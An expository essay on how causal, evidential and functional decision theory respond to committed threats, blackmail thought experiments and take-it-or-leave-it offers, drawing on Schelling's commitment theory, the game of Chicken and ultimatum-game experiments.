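# Causal Decision Theory and Committed Threats: Why Causal Reasoners Yield and What It Costs Them

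## What are causal decision theory and strategic commitment?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a rational agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Philosophers developed it from the early 1970s onward, largely in response to a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. A strategic commitment is a step an agent takes to remove or penalise some of its own later options, so that others can count on what it will do. The idea comes from the economics of bargaining, and Thomas Schelling wrote the classic treatment of it in 1956.

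A committed threat is a strategic commitment to punish a target that refuses a demand, even though the punishment would also hurt the threatener. A target that follows CDT treats the commitment as a settled fact and gives in if meeting the demand would harm it less than the punishment. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to commit to such a threat. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a fault in CDT. Economists, game theorists and, more recently, researchers on conflict between AI systems have worked on parts of the same problem.

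### Expected utility and the causal rule

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome if a) × U(outcome)

Most of the philosophical difficulty is in interpreting "if" in the phrase "the probability of an outcome if an act is performed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who argues that studying is pointless because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He mistakenly uses the same probability of passing for both acts, although studying raises it. Suppose passing adds 10 to his utility, the effort of studying subtracts 2, and studying raises his chance of passing from 40% to 80%. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.8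 × 10 − 2 = 6, and not studying has 0.4 × 10 = 4.

So the probabilities have to depend on the act, either because the act affects the state of the world or because it is evidence about it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but the first toss doesn't cause the second result. An act can likewise be evidence of a good state of the world without producing it, but a causal reasoner counts only what the act would produce.

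The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied a notation for this, the do-operator. In the version that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use, an agent following CDT picks the act d with the highest value of

E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

where E stands for expectation, U for utility, D for the decision and Obs for whatever the agent has observed. To work the value out, the agent starts from a graph with an arrow running from each cause to its direct effects. It sets D to d and touches nothing else. It then follows the arrows outward from D and recomputes every variable they lead to. Everything that does not lie downstream of the decision keeps the probability it had before. Ordinary conditioning, written E[U | D = d], works differently, because to learn that an agent chose d is also to learn something about what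 made it choose d, and about anything else those causes brought about. The do-operator cuts the link between the act and the act's own causes.

The philosopher David Lewis reached the same result in 1981 without special notation. He divided the possibilities into what he called dependency hypotheses, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on its present acts. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis K and computes

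EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

The weights P(K) are the same for every act. K includes such things as a decision someone else made yesterday or a device already running. The agent may be unsure about these things and may update on news of them, but it will not count any of its options as a way of changing them.

### Newcomb's problem and two rival rules

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

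If the opaque box is full with probability p, a causal reasoner values taking one box at p × 1,000,000 dollars and taking both at p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 dollars, because neither act has any causal influence on p. Taking both is therefore worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever p is. The predictor can follow this argument too, so the opaque box is usually empty and the causal reasoner usually gets 1,000 dollars.

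Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome if the agent learned of it. Its formula is the one above with plain conditioning in place of the do-operator: E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]. If the agent takes a single box, that box is full with probability 99%, so the act is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. Taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. An evidential reasoner therefore takes one box and usually gets a million dollars.

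Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same answer for another reason. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must show the same sum although neither affects the other. An FDT agent applies the do-operator to the output of the shared calculation, so the prediction changes along with the act, and the expected payoffs are again 990,000 against 11,000. FDT differs from EDT when a correlation involves no prediction. In a well-known case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke,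 since a lesion does not run anyone's decision procedure.

The rules also disagree if both Newcomb boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. The agent's choice then provides no further evidence about the contents, so an evidential reasoner takes both boxes, as a causal one does. An FDT agent still takes only the million. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to updatelessness. A policy is a plan for what to do in each situation an agent may meet, and an updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed its situation, whatever it has observed since. Their formula for FDT applies the do-operator to the policy and omits the term for observations. On their analysis, an updateless version of CDT would also take one box here, so the result comes from updatelessness rather than from FDT's unusual notion of dependence. The distinction matters for threats because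 a target typically learns of a commitment before it has to respond.

Pearl showed how to recover the causal structure that CDT relies on from observation and experiment. Nobody has a comparable method for FDT, which requires knowing which facts in the world depend on the output of a given procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. It does no harm in the simple cases above, because they specify the dependence. It matters more when a real opponent has made only a rough guess at how one reasons.

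People seldom meet predictors this good. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to meet them more often, because others can copy or inspect an AI system's code. Even among people, it is fairly common for a worse act to go with a good state that it does not cause, which is the essential feature of the problem. One example is a prisoner's dilemma between two players who know that they think alike. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but each expects the other to make the same choice, and both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected.

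A causal reasoner has one way to get the million, which is to commit before the predictor looks. Suppose someone offers the agent a binding contract at that stage to take only the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would eagerly accept. Because signing comes before the prediction and affects it, signing causes the box to be full with probability 99% and raises the agent's expected takings from 11,000 dollars to 990,000. After the prediction, the same contract would be worthless to the agent. A CDT agent therefore places a high value on binding itself early, provided that someone whose actions affect the outcome will notice.

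### Schelling's theory of commitment

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the same kind of step in ordinary bargaining. The essay looks at cases where more for one side means less for the other, such as negotiating the price of a business with a single interested buyer, or two dynamite trucks meeting on a road wide enough for one. Both sides prefer a range of outcomes to no agreement. At any point in that range, at least one side would accept slightly worse terms rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it. These preferences alone therefore don't determine the outcome. Schelling argued that tactics do, particularly those in which a side voluntarily and irreversibly gives up its freedom of choice.

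His main example is a house worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer who wants to pay no more than 16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so a claim that 16,000 is the limit will not convince him. The buyer makes the claim true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000 for the house. At any higher price he would gain less than 4,000 on the house and lose 5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. At exactly 16,000 he gains 4,000. If the seller prefers 16,000 to keeping the house, he sells at that price. If the bet were only 3,000, the buyer would still come out ahead at 16,900, and the seller could hold out for that price.

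Schelling points out a weakness in contracts of this kind. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at 16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. The bet then only changes whom the seller bargains with. To prevent this, the buyer needs a third party whom the seller cannot easily reach, or so many third parties that buying them all out costs too much.

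To set aside such practical problems, Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone accepts the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer who says "16,000, cross my heart" has made a final offer, and wins unless the seller has already said "19,000, cross my heart". If each side knows the other's true limit, whoever vows first wins, because the other party is then solely responsible for whether there is a deal and accepts the offer. If they bargain by letter and their vows cross in the post, there is no sale. If only some people are bound by the words and everyone knows who they are, those people have an advantage over the rest, whose firmest statements can still be taken for haggling.

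Real bargainers have less perfect ways to commit themselves. A buyer can send an agent whose board has authorised at most 16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Union officials who want 2 dollars an hour and expect an offer of 1.60 can persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would accept much less than 2 dollars. The officials then could not accept such an offer even if they wanted to. A government can negotiate under a statute that its legislature will not be back in time to amend. In each case the negotiator gains by having less authority, contrary to the common idea that bargaining power comes from having more money, skill or room for manoeuvre.

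Threats need commitment even more than offers do. A firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does, or a country that says it will fight if attacked, may only be describing what it would want to do anyway. Such a statement is a warning, which works by informing the other side, and both parties are better off if it deters the other side. In a threat proper, the speaker announces an act they would not want to perform when the time came, such as ramming a car that does not give way or calling a long strike over a few cents. The threatener has no incentive to carry out the act, either before the event or after. But they do have an incentive to bind themselves to it, because the gain comes from the threat itself, and if the threat works they never have to act on it.

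A threat need not hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling made this point with the example of someone who threatens to smash an old car with a new one, and Slantchev (2014) also argues for it in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes. Whether a threat works depends on whether the target believes that the threatener will carry it out after a refusal, and whether the target would then lose more than they would lose by complying.

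Schelling explained commitment using the "last clear chance" doctrine from accident law. The last clear chance belongs to whichever party could still have prevented the collision after the other no longer could. By making a commitment, one party deliberately leaves that chance to the other. If one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other sees this, only the second driver can prevent the crash, so he has to give way.

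For this to work, the commitment must be irrevocable, or at least too damaging to revoke, so the bet that the seller can buy out does not qualify. It must also be visible. A union that stakes its reputation on a wage gains nothing if the settlement will stay secret, because nobody could hold a retreat against it. Finally, the other side must understand the commitment. Schelling notes that the threat of mutual destruction is useless against an adversary too unintelligent to grasp it. A commitment that lacks any of these features needlessly gives up flexibility. Even one that has them all may fix a position beyond what the other side can concede, or come after the other side has bound itself.

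### Equilibrium and the game of Chicken

Game theory makes these claims exact. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that the basic reason for using it is that any other prediction would undermine itself if everyone believed it, because at least one player would prefer to deviate from it. When a game has several equilibria, this argument does not help to choose among them.

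A Nash equilibrium can also depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. In the union example, suppose a raise is worth 5 to the leaders and costs the firm 5, while a strike would cost the leaders 20 and the firm 50. It is a Nash equilibrium for the leaders to plan to strike if the firm refuses and for the firm to grant the raise. The firm would lose 50 instead of 5 by refusing, and the leaders would gain nothing by changing a plan they never have to carry out. But if the firm did refuse, the leaders would lose 20 by striking and nothing by going back to work, so they would go back to work.

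The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter concept in 1965 that excludes such cases. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player's plan is a best reply at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches, so no one relies on a threat they would not carry out. In a simple game like this one, we can find it by starting with the last move and working backwards. The leaders would not strike, so the firm refuses, and there is no raise. Commitment works by changing which threats a player would carry out. Suppose the game has an earlier move in which the leaders stir up their members so much that the leaders would lose their posts if they backed down, and they value those posts at more than 20. They would now strike after a refusal. The firm foresees this, so the only subgame-perfect outcome is that it grants the raise.

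Selten's interest in this problem came partly from Schelling. Myerson recounts that game theorists in the 1950s mostly studied models that left out the timing of moves and assumed that players could make binding agreements. Schelling's examples depended on the order of moves and on whether people could bind themselves. In 1964 Selten remarked that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves, which the usual approach had assumed away.

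The game that brings out the value of moving first most simply is Chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both lose most if neither does. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, uses these payoffs, with driver 1's first in each cell:

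| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Driver 1 drives straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If driver 2 is going to swerve, driver 1 does best to drive straight, getting 1 instead of 0. If driver 2 is going to drive straight, driver 1 does best to swerve, getting −1 instead of −10. The same is true with the drivers exchanged, so there are two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses at random. Let q be the probability that the other driver goes straight. A driver who swerves then gets −q on average, and one who goes straight gets (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q. A driver is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at q = 0.1. Each driver therefore goes straight 10% of the time, and they crash in 1% of games. Each gets −0.1 on average, slightly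 less than the 0 they would get if both always swerved.

Now suppose driver 1 tears out the steering wheel and throws it out the window where driver 2 can see. Driver 1 can no longer swerve, so the top row of the table is gone. Driver 2 gets −1 for swerving and −10 for driving on, and therefore swerves. The only one of the three equilibria left is the one driver 1 likes best, and driver 1 obtained it only by giving up an option.

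Driver 1 can also commit without discarding the wheel. Slantchev lists three ways to make a commitment credible: reducing one's freedom of action, manipulating one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Discarding the wheel is an example of the first. For the second, driver 1 could sign a contract to pay a penalty for swerving. The penalty would have to exceed 9 to make swerving in front of an oncoming car worse for driver 1 than crashing. The third can require even less. Driver 2 prefers to swerve once the chance that driver 1 will go straight exceeds 10%, so a steering wheel that visibly jams one time in five is enough.

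This depends on driver 2 seeing the wheel go out of the window. Suppose driver 2 doesn't notice and still drives straight 10% of the time, as in the random equilibrium. Driver 1's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, the same as before, but the chance of a crash rises from 1% to 10%.

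## Why does a causal reasoner yield to a committed threat?

A driver in Chicken who sees the other driver's steering wheel go out of the window swerves, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. The target of a committed threat makes the same kind of comparison. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, from a threat, which fixes a course of reaction. The driver without a wheel goes straight whatever happens, but a threatener binds itself to do harm only if the target refuses, so the target can avoid the harm by meeting the demand.

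Suppose a threatener demands 20 units of utility from a target. Carrying out the threat would cost the target 100 and the threatener 10. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target yields | +20 | −20 |
| The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −10 | −100 |
| The target refuses and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

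These payoffs meet the conditions for a true threat in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, which models extortion as a small game. The victim's surrender is the best outcome for the extorter but leaves the victim worse off than if nothing had happened. Carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than backing down or never making it.

### The target's calculation

Let p be the probability that the threatener will punish a refusal. In Lewis's terms, the target has two dependency hypotheses to consider. Under the first, which has probability p, a refusal leads to punishment. Under the second, it leads to nothing. Yielding costs 20 in either case, so:

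EU(yield) = −20

EU(refuse) = p × (−100) + (1 − p) × 0 = −100p

A causal reasoner yields when 100p is more than 20, that is, when p exceeds 0.2. If the threat is committed, p is 1, and the target gives up 20 to avoid losing 100.

A causal reasoner may know that it was threatened only because the threatener studied it and concluded that it would pay. It still gives this no weight when deciding whether to pay, because its reply can't change what the threatener concluded earlier. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe such an agent's reasoning in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. The agent wishes the threat had never been made, but now that it has been, it considers paying bad and refusing worse.

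More generally, if the demand is d and the damage is h, the target yields whenever p × h is greater than d. Against a committed threat of 100, it would pay anything less than 100, so a threatener who knows this has no reason to demand only 20.

In practice the target may doubt that the threatener will carry out the threat. Once the target has refused, the threat has failed, and both sides would prefer that the threatener did not carry it out. Schelling concludes that any loophole the threatener leaves itself weakens the threat if the target can see it. He therefore advises a threatener to define exactly what will trigger the punishment and to leave as little as possible to its own judgement. If the target in the example thinks there is an 85% chance that the threatener will find an excuse not to punish, p is only 0.15. The expected loss from refusing is then 15, and a causal reasoner refuses.

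### The threatener's calculation

A threatener that has bound itself gains 20 if the target yields and loses 10 if it refuses. If the target yields with probability r, the threat is worth making when

20r − 10(1 − r) > 0

which is when r is greater than 10/(20 + 10), or one third. Against a causal reasoner that has seen and understood the commitment, r is close to 1. The threatener can then expect to gain almost 20, and would pay up to that much for a way of binding itself.

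The threat can still fail, for instance if the target doesn't notice it or has already committed to refusing. Schelling showed that a threatener can lose less from such failures by committing to punish only with some probability. In the example, any probability of punishment above 0.2 still makes a causal reasoner yield, but the expected loss from a failed threat falls from 10 to just over 2. If the probability of failure doesn't depend on the size of the threat, the threat is now worth making when r exceeds about 1/11, or 9%.

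Suppose only a quarter of targets yield. A threat of certain punishment then earns the threatener an average of 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10 = −2.5, so it should not make the threat. If the same share yields to a one-in-four chance of punishment, the average is 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 2.5, or about 3.1. A threatener that can commit to punishing with a fixed probability can therefore profit even when most of its threats fail.

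### Threats between two causal reasoners

Now suppose that both parties follow CDT, meet only once, and cannot bind themselves. If the target refuses, the threatener treats the refusal as settled, just as the target of a committed threat treats the commitment as settled. Punishing the target would lower the threatener's payoff by 10 and backing down would not lower it, so the threatener backs down, like the union leaders who would not strike. The target foresees this, sets p at 0 and refuses, so the threatener gets nothing.

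A causal reasoner disregards what is already past, so it yields to a committed threat. For the same reason, it won't carry out a threat of its own when doing so would leave it worse off. Two causal reasoners without commitment devices therefore can't credibly make such threats against each other. A causal reasoner is vulnerable only to a rival that can bind itself, and that rival may also follow CDT, since a CDT agent gains by binding itself early.

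Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible. A driver in Chicken can also use two of them: binding oneself irrevocably and putting up a forfeit, which must be worth more than 10 in the running example. The other two are making the victim unsure of what would be rational, and being or appearing irrational. These methods may leave the victim uncertain, but they work against a causal reasoner once its estimate of p rises above 0.2.

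Models in Schelling's tradition often assume that threateners can commit. *Credible Threats* (2025) instead derives this ability from anger and frustration. A threatener who would get more than 10 units of satisfaction from hurting a target that had refused needs no commitment device, because it would want to carry out the threat. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), autonomous AI agents could also serve as commitment devices that act on complex conditions, which would help parties cooperate when they don't trust each other but would also make extortion easier.

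### Mechanical blackmail

In the running example, p summarises everything the target believes about the threatener. Decision theorists use a more detailed case to show how the three rules can lead to different choices. Yudkowsky and Soares call it mechanical blackmail and base it on an example from Soares and Fallenstein, in which a researcher uses a computer virus to demand 100 million dollars from an AI system that trades shares.

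A blackmailer has information that incriminates both itself and the agent. It has written a program that will publish the information, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, the blackmailer cannot stop it. The blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate itself, so it starts the program only if it predicts that the agent will pay, and it predicts perfectly. The program sends the agent a letter. What should the agent do when the letter arrives?

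A CDT agent pays because paying causes a loss of $1,000 and refusing causes a loss of $1,000,000. The program is already running, and the agent's reply cannot change that.

An EDT agent also pays, although it gives weight to evidence that a CDT agent ignores. Before any letter arrived, learning that it would refuse would have been good news for the agent, since the blackmailer would then have left it alone. But the agent has now updated on the letter. Given that the program is running, refusing is no longer evidence that the agent escaped blackmail, only that it will lose $1,000,000.

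An FDT agent refuses to pay. It compares what happens if its decision procedure outputs "pay" on receiving such a letter with what happens if it outputs "refuse". If the output is to pay, the blackmailer predicts this and starts the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is to refuse, the blackmailer predicts that and never starts the program, so the agent loses nothing. The agent makes this comparison while holding the letter, but still counts the world without a letter as the result of refusing. In practice, the blackmailer foresees the refusal and sends no letter.

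With a perfect predictor, then, nobody ever sees an FDT agent refuse at a cost. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer that wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while an agent that pays always loses $1,000. The FDT agent still refuses, even with the letter in its hand and a real loss of $1,000,000 to follow. The break-even error rate is 0.1%, and above that it pays. (Their own example of a rate at which it pays is 0.011%, apparently a slip for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.)

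Soares and Fallenstein trace the disagreement to whether an agent evaluates acts or policies. They point out that someone who follows CDT would build an agent for this situation that refuses, because the design influences the blackmailer's prediction. But the same person would pay on receiving the letter. An updateless version of CDT would refuse, as an FDT agent does.

An ordinary CDT or EDT agent would therefore pay to bind itself to refuse, but only before the blackmailer makes its prediction, as with the contract in Newcomb's problem. Schelling similarly advises people to show obstinacy or disbelief before the other side commits itself. Being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the other side has already committed to the threat. Whether this counts against CDT is disputed. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, lists blackmail among the standard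 cases in which it would be better to be irrational.

### How well must the threatener predict?

Real threateners make more mistakes than the blackmailer in this story. Suppose the threatener in the running example is responsive, meaning it threatens only targets it expects to yield. It predicts any target's policy correctly with probability q.

A target with a policy of yielding receives a threat whenever the threatener predicts it correctly, and pays 20 each time. A target with a policy of refusing receives a threat only when the threatener gets it wrong, and then loses 100. The expected costs are:

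Cost of yielding = 20q

Cost of refusing = 100(1 − q)

Refusing results in a smaller loss when 100(1 − q) < 20q. This simplifies to 100 < 120q, so q must exceed 5/6, or about 83%.

| Accuracy q | Cost of yielding | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 50 |
| 80% | 16 | 20 |
| 83.3% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 90% | 18 | 10 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 1 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 |

For a demand d and damage h, the threatener's accuracy must exceed h/(h + d) before refusing is worthwhile. This threshold rises as the damage grows relative to the demand. In mechanical blackmail, the damage is a thousand times the demand, so the threshold is about 99.9%. A threatener that asks for little and can destroy a lot is therefore hard to resist on these grounds, unless it judges its targets extremely well.

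The threshold also depends on which mistakes the threatener makes. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it never overlooks a target that would pay. Under that assumption, a target that yields loses the full 20 in the running example, and refusing is better if the threatener recognises refusers more than 80% of the time.

These figures compare policies, and a causal reasoner uses them only if it can still influence the prediction. Take q = 90%. If the target can choose and reveal its policy before the threatener looks, it chooses to refuse, because it loses 10 on average by refusing and 18 by yielding. If the threat has already arrived, q no longer matters, and the target yields because it would lose 20 by yielding and 100 by refusing. An agent that refuses at this point loses the full 100, which happens to one refuser in ten. If the threatener threatens everyone without predicting, a refuser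 loses 100 every time and prevents no threats.

Whether threats are profitable depends on how many targets would yield. Suppose the threatener is 90% accurate and faces 1,000 targets, of which 50 would yield. It correctly identifies 45 of those 50 but also mistakes 95 of the 950 refusers for yielders. If it threatens all 140, it gains 45 × 20 = 900 and loses 95 × 10 = 950, so it would do better to threaten nobody. If 100 of the 1,000 would yield, it would threaten 90 of them along with 90 refusers and come out 900 ahead. Targets that yield thus keep threats profitable, and some of the resulting punishment falls on targets that refuse.

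### XOR blackmail

CDT agents do resist one kind of blackmail that works on EDT agents. This case also comes from Soares and Fallenstein. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version with termites. It is named after "exclusive or", a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

An agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 if asked by letter. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. The agent receives the letter, which explains this condition, and knows that the explanation is correct.

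An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying is much better news than refusing. If the agent pays, there are no termites and it loses only $1,000, while if it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000.

A CDT agent refuses. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, work through the case with a causal graph in which the infestation lies upstream of the act. Setting the act to "pay" or "refuse" leaves the probability of termites as it was. If that probability is t, then

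EU(pay) = −1,000,000t − 1,000

EU(refuse) = −1,000,000t

and refusing is better by $1,000 whatever t is.

An FDT agent also refuses, but for a different reason. In its hypotheticals, its policy affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. Suppose 1% of houses are infested. An agent that would pay gets the letter in the other 99% of cases, so it loses an average of $990 in payments on top of the $10,000 it expects to lose to termites. An agent that would refuse gets the letter only when its house has termites, and its expected loss is just the $10,000.

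The sums were larger in the original version. An AI system that invests in shares faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the sender of the letter asks for $100 million. An agent that pays receives the letter 99.6% of the time and loses an average of about $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that refuses.

Defenders of EDT usually reply to cases like the smoking lesion that an agent that knows its own desires already has the evidence its act would provide, so the act is no longer bad news. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this reply fails here, because the agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly. The connection between paying and having no termites comes from the predictor's rule for sending the letter, so self-knowledge doesn't remove it.

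A CDT agent refuses to pay because it reasons that if it had paid, the letter would still have come and its house would be in the same condition. If the house has termites, this implies that a predictor it knows to be infallible would have made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the agent's losses in other problems to the same flaw. The flaw does no harm here because the sender has no control over the termites and refusing triggers nothing. In mechanical blackmail, refusing lets the program publish, so the CDT agent pays.

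## Why does it accept a minimal take-it-or-leave-it offer?

A committed threat leaves its target worse off than if the threatener had never approached. A causal reasoner can also do badly when there is only a gain to divide. Economists study such divisions with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of a sum and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

### Ten dollars by backward induction

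Suppose the sum is 10 dollars, offers come in whole cents, the two players meet once, and each cares only about its own money. Backward induction starts with the responder, who moves last. If the offer is x, accepting is worth x and rejecting is worth 0, so a causal reasoner accepts any positive amount. As with a threat, it ignores why the other side made the offer.

The proposer foresees this. Offering 5 dollars would leave it with 5, offering 1 dollar with 9, and offering 1 cent with 9.99. The responder would accept any of these offers, so the proposer offers 1 cent. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, point out a second subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder, who gets nothing either way, accepts.

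Many more splits are Nash equilibria, as Güth and Kocher (2013) show in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*. Suppose the responder plans to reject anything below 5 dollars and the proposer offers exactly 5. A lower offer would earn the proposer nothing, and the responder can't do better than accept 5, so neither gains by changing only its own plan. The same argument works for a minimum of 2 dollars or 9. Subgame perfection excludes these equilibria because a responder with a minimum of 5 would still prefer an offer of 4 to nothing. Its plan to reject is a threat it would not carry out, like the union leaders' threat to strike.

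A responder who can bind itself first can get almost the whole sum. In *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, the sum is 100 dollars, and the responder promises that if she accepts less than 99.99, she will pay a friend 10,000 dollars. A proposer who knows this offers 99.99 and keeps a cent. Someone else has to enforce the penalty, because if she only vowed privately to throw the money away after accepting a low offer, she would have no reason to keep the vow once she had the money. So in the ten-dollar game, a causal reasoner may get 1 cent or 9.99 dollars, depending on whether it can bind itself before the proposer does.

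### Bargaining without a fixed last word

The rules of the ultimatum game make the proposer's offer final. In most bargaining, a responder offered 1 cent can ask for 5 dollars instead, and the proposer would rather settle for 5 than get nothing. As in Schelling's house sale, there is a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal.

The proposer can make its offer final by signing a contract, like the house buyer's bet, to pay a third party 10 dollars if it settles for less than 9.99 dollars. It then prefers no deal to any deal that gives the responder more than 1 cent. A responder that knows about the contract can still make counteroffers, but it expects the proposer to refuse them, so it again has to choose between 1 cent and nothing.

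A responder who can make a counteroffer can hold out only for what will be left to divide at that point. In 1985, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested a two-round game in which a rejection shrank the sum to a quarter and the players then swapped roles. If the sum started at 10 dollars, for example, the responder could reject the first offer, propose a split of the remaining 2.50, and expect to keep almost all of it. The first proposer therefore has to offer about 2.50 and keeps about 7.50. If the sum did not shrink, the responder could hold out for nearly all of it. The experimenters concluded that, with a little practice, people play such games roughly as backward induction predicts. According to Güth and Kocher, later experiments with several rounds hardly ever confirmed this.

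### How people play

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, reported the first experiment on the ultimatum game. In each of 21 pairs, a proposer divided between 4 and 10 German marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, give the average offer as 37%, with an equal split in 7 of the 21 cases. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. When the players returned a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half, but responders still rejected five of the 21 offers.

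The same paper contains a second game that few people discuss. One player sorts five black and nine white chips into two piles, and the other chooses a pile. Black chips are worth 2 to both players, while white chips are worth 2 to the first player and 1 to the second. If the first player separates the colours, the second does best to take the black chips, which gives the first player 18 and the second 10. Taking the white chips instead would reduce the second player's payoff by only 1 and the first player's by 8. The second player can therefore punish greed by giving up very little, yet van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014), in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, report that backward induction predicted behaviour much better here than in the ultimatum game. One explanation they offer is that people have to do some arithmetic before they notice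 that the split is unfair.

Later ultimatum game experiments confirmed the original finding. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the sum and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. The median sum was 10 dollars. Average offers ranged across studies from 26% among 21 participants in Peru to 51% among 11 in Japan.

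Responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50%. Most reject offers of 20% or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*, a paper on ultimatum and related games. Güth and Kocher note that, given how often people reject offers, a proposer earns the most by offering 40% or 50%. A proposer who cares only about money should therefore make a fairly generous offer to a person, though it should offer just a cent to a causal reasoner who cares only about money.

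Proposers seem to understand this. Forsythe and colleagues compared the ultimatum game with a version in which the second player cannot refuse. With 5 dollars at stake, 65% of proposers in the ultimatum game offered at least half. In the version without refusal, only 21% did, and 36% gave nothing. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016), a survey of such experiments, also describes one by Straub and Murnighan in which responders were less willing to accept a minimal offer when they knew the total sum. Asked for the lowest offer they would take, 29 of 45 people said 1 cent when they didn't know the total, but only 11 did when they knew it.

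### Higher stakes

Rejecting 2 dollars out of 10 is a small sacrifice. Several experimenters tested whether people still refuse when it costs them more by working in countries where their budgets were worth many hours of wages. Slonim and Roth ran ten-round games in Slovakia, with a new partner each round, for sums equal to about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours of pay. Responders rejected 17.1% of all offers at the lowest stake, 12.1% at the middle one and 8.8% at the highest. When offered less than half, they rejected 25.6%, 16.0% and 13.6%. The first round alone showed no detectable difference. At the higher stakes, proposers gradually learned to offer less.

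Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, went much further. They recruited 458 people in eight villages in north-west India, each of whom played once. Because proposers rarely make very low offers of their own accord, the instructions explained to them why a responder might accept one. It worked: 88% of offers were below 30% of the sum. Karagözoğlu and Urhan give these rejection rates for what the experimenters called the no-wealth treatment:

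| Sum to divide | Approximate hours of pay | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rupees | 1.6 | 46% |
| 200 rupees | 16 | 36% |
| 2,000 rupees | 160 | 20% |
| 20,000 rupees | 1,600 | 0% |

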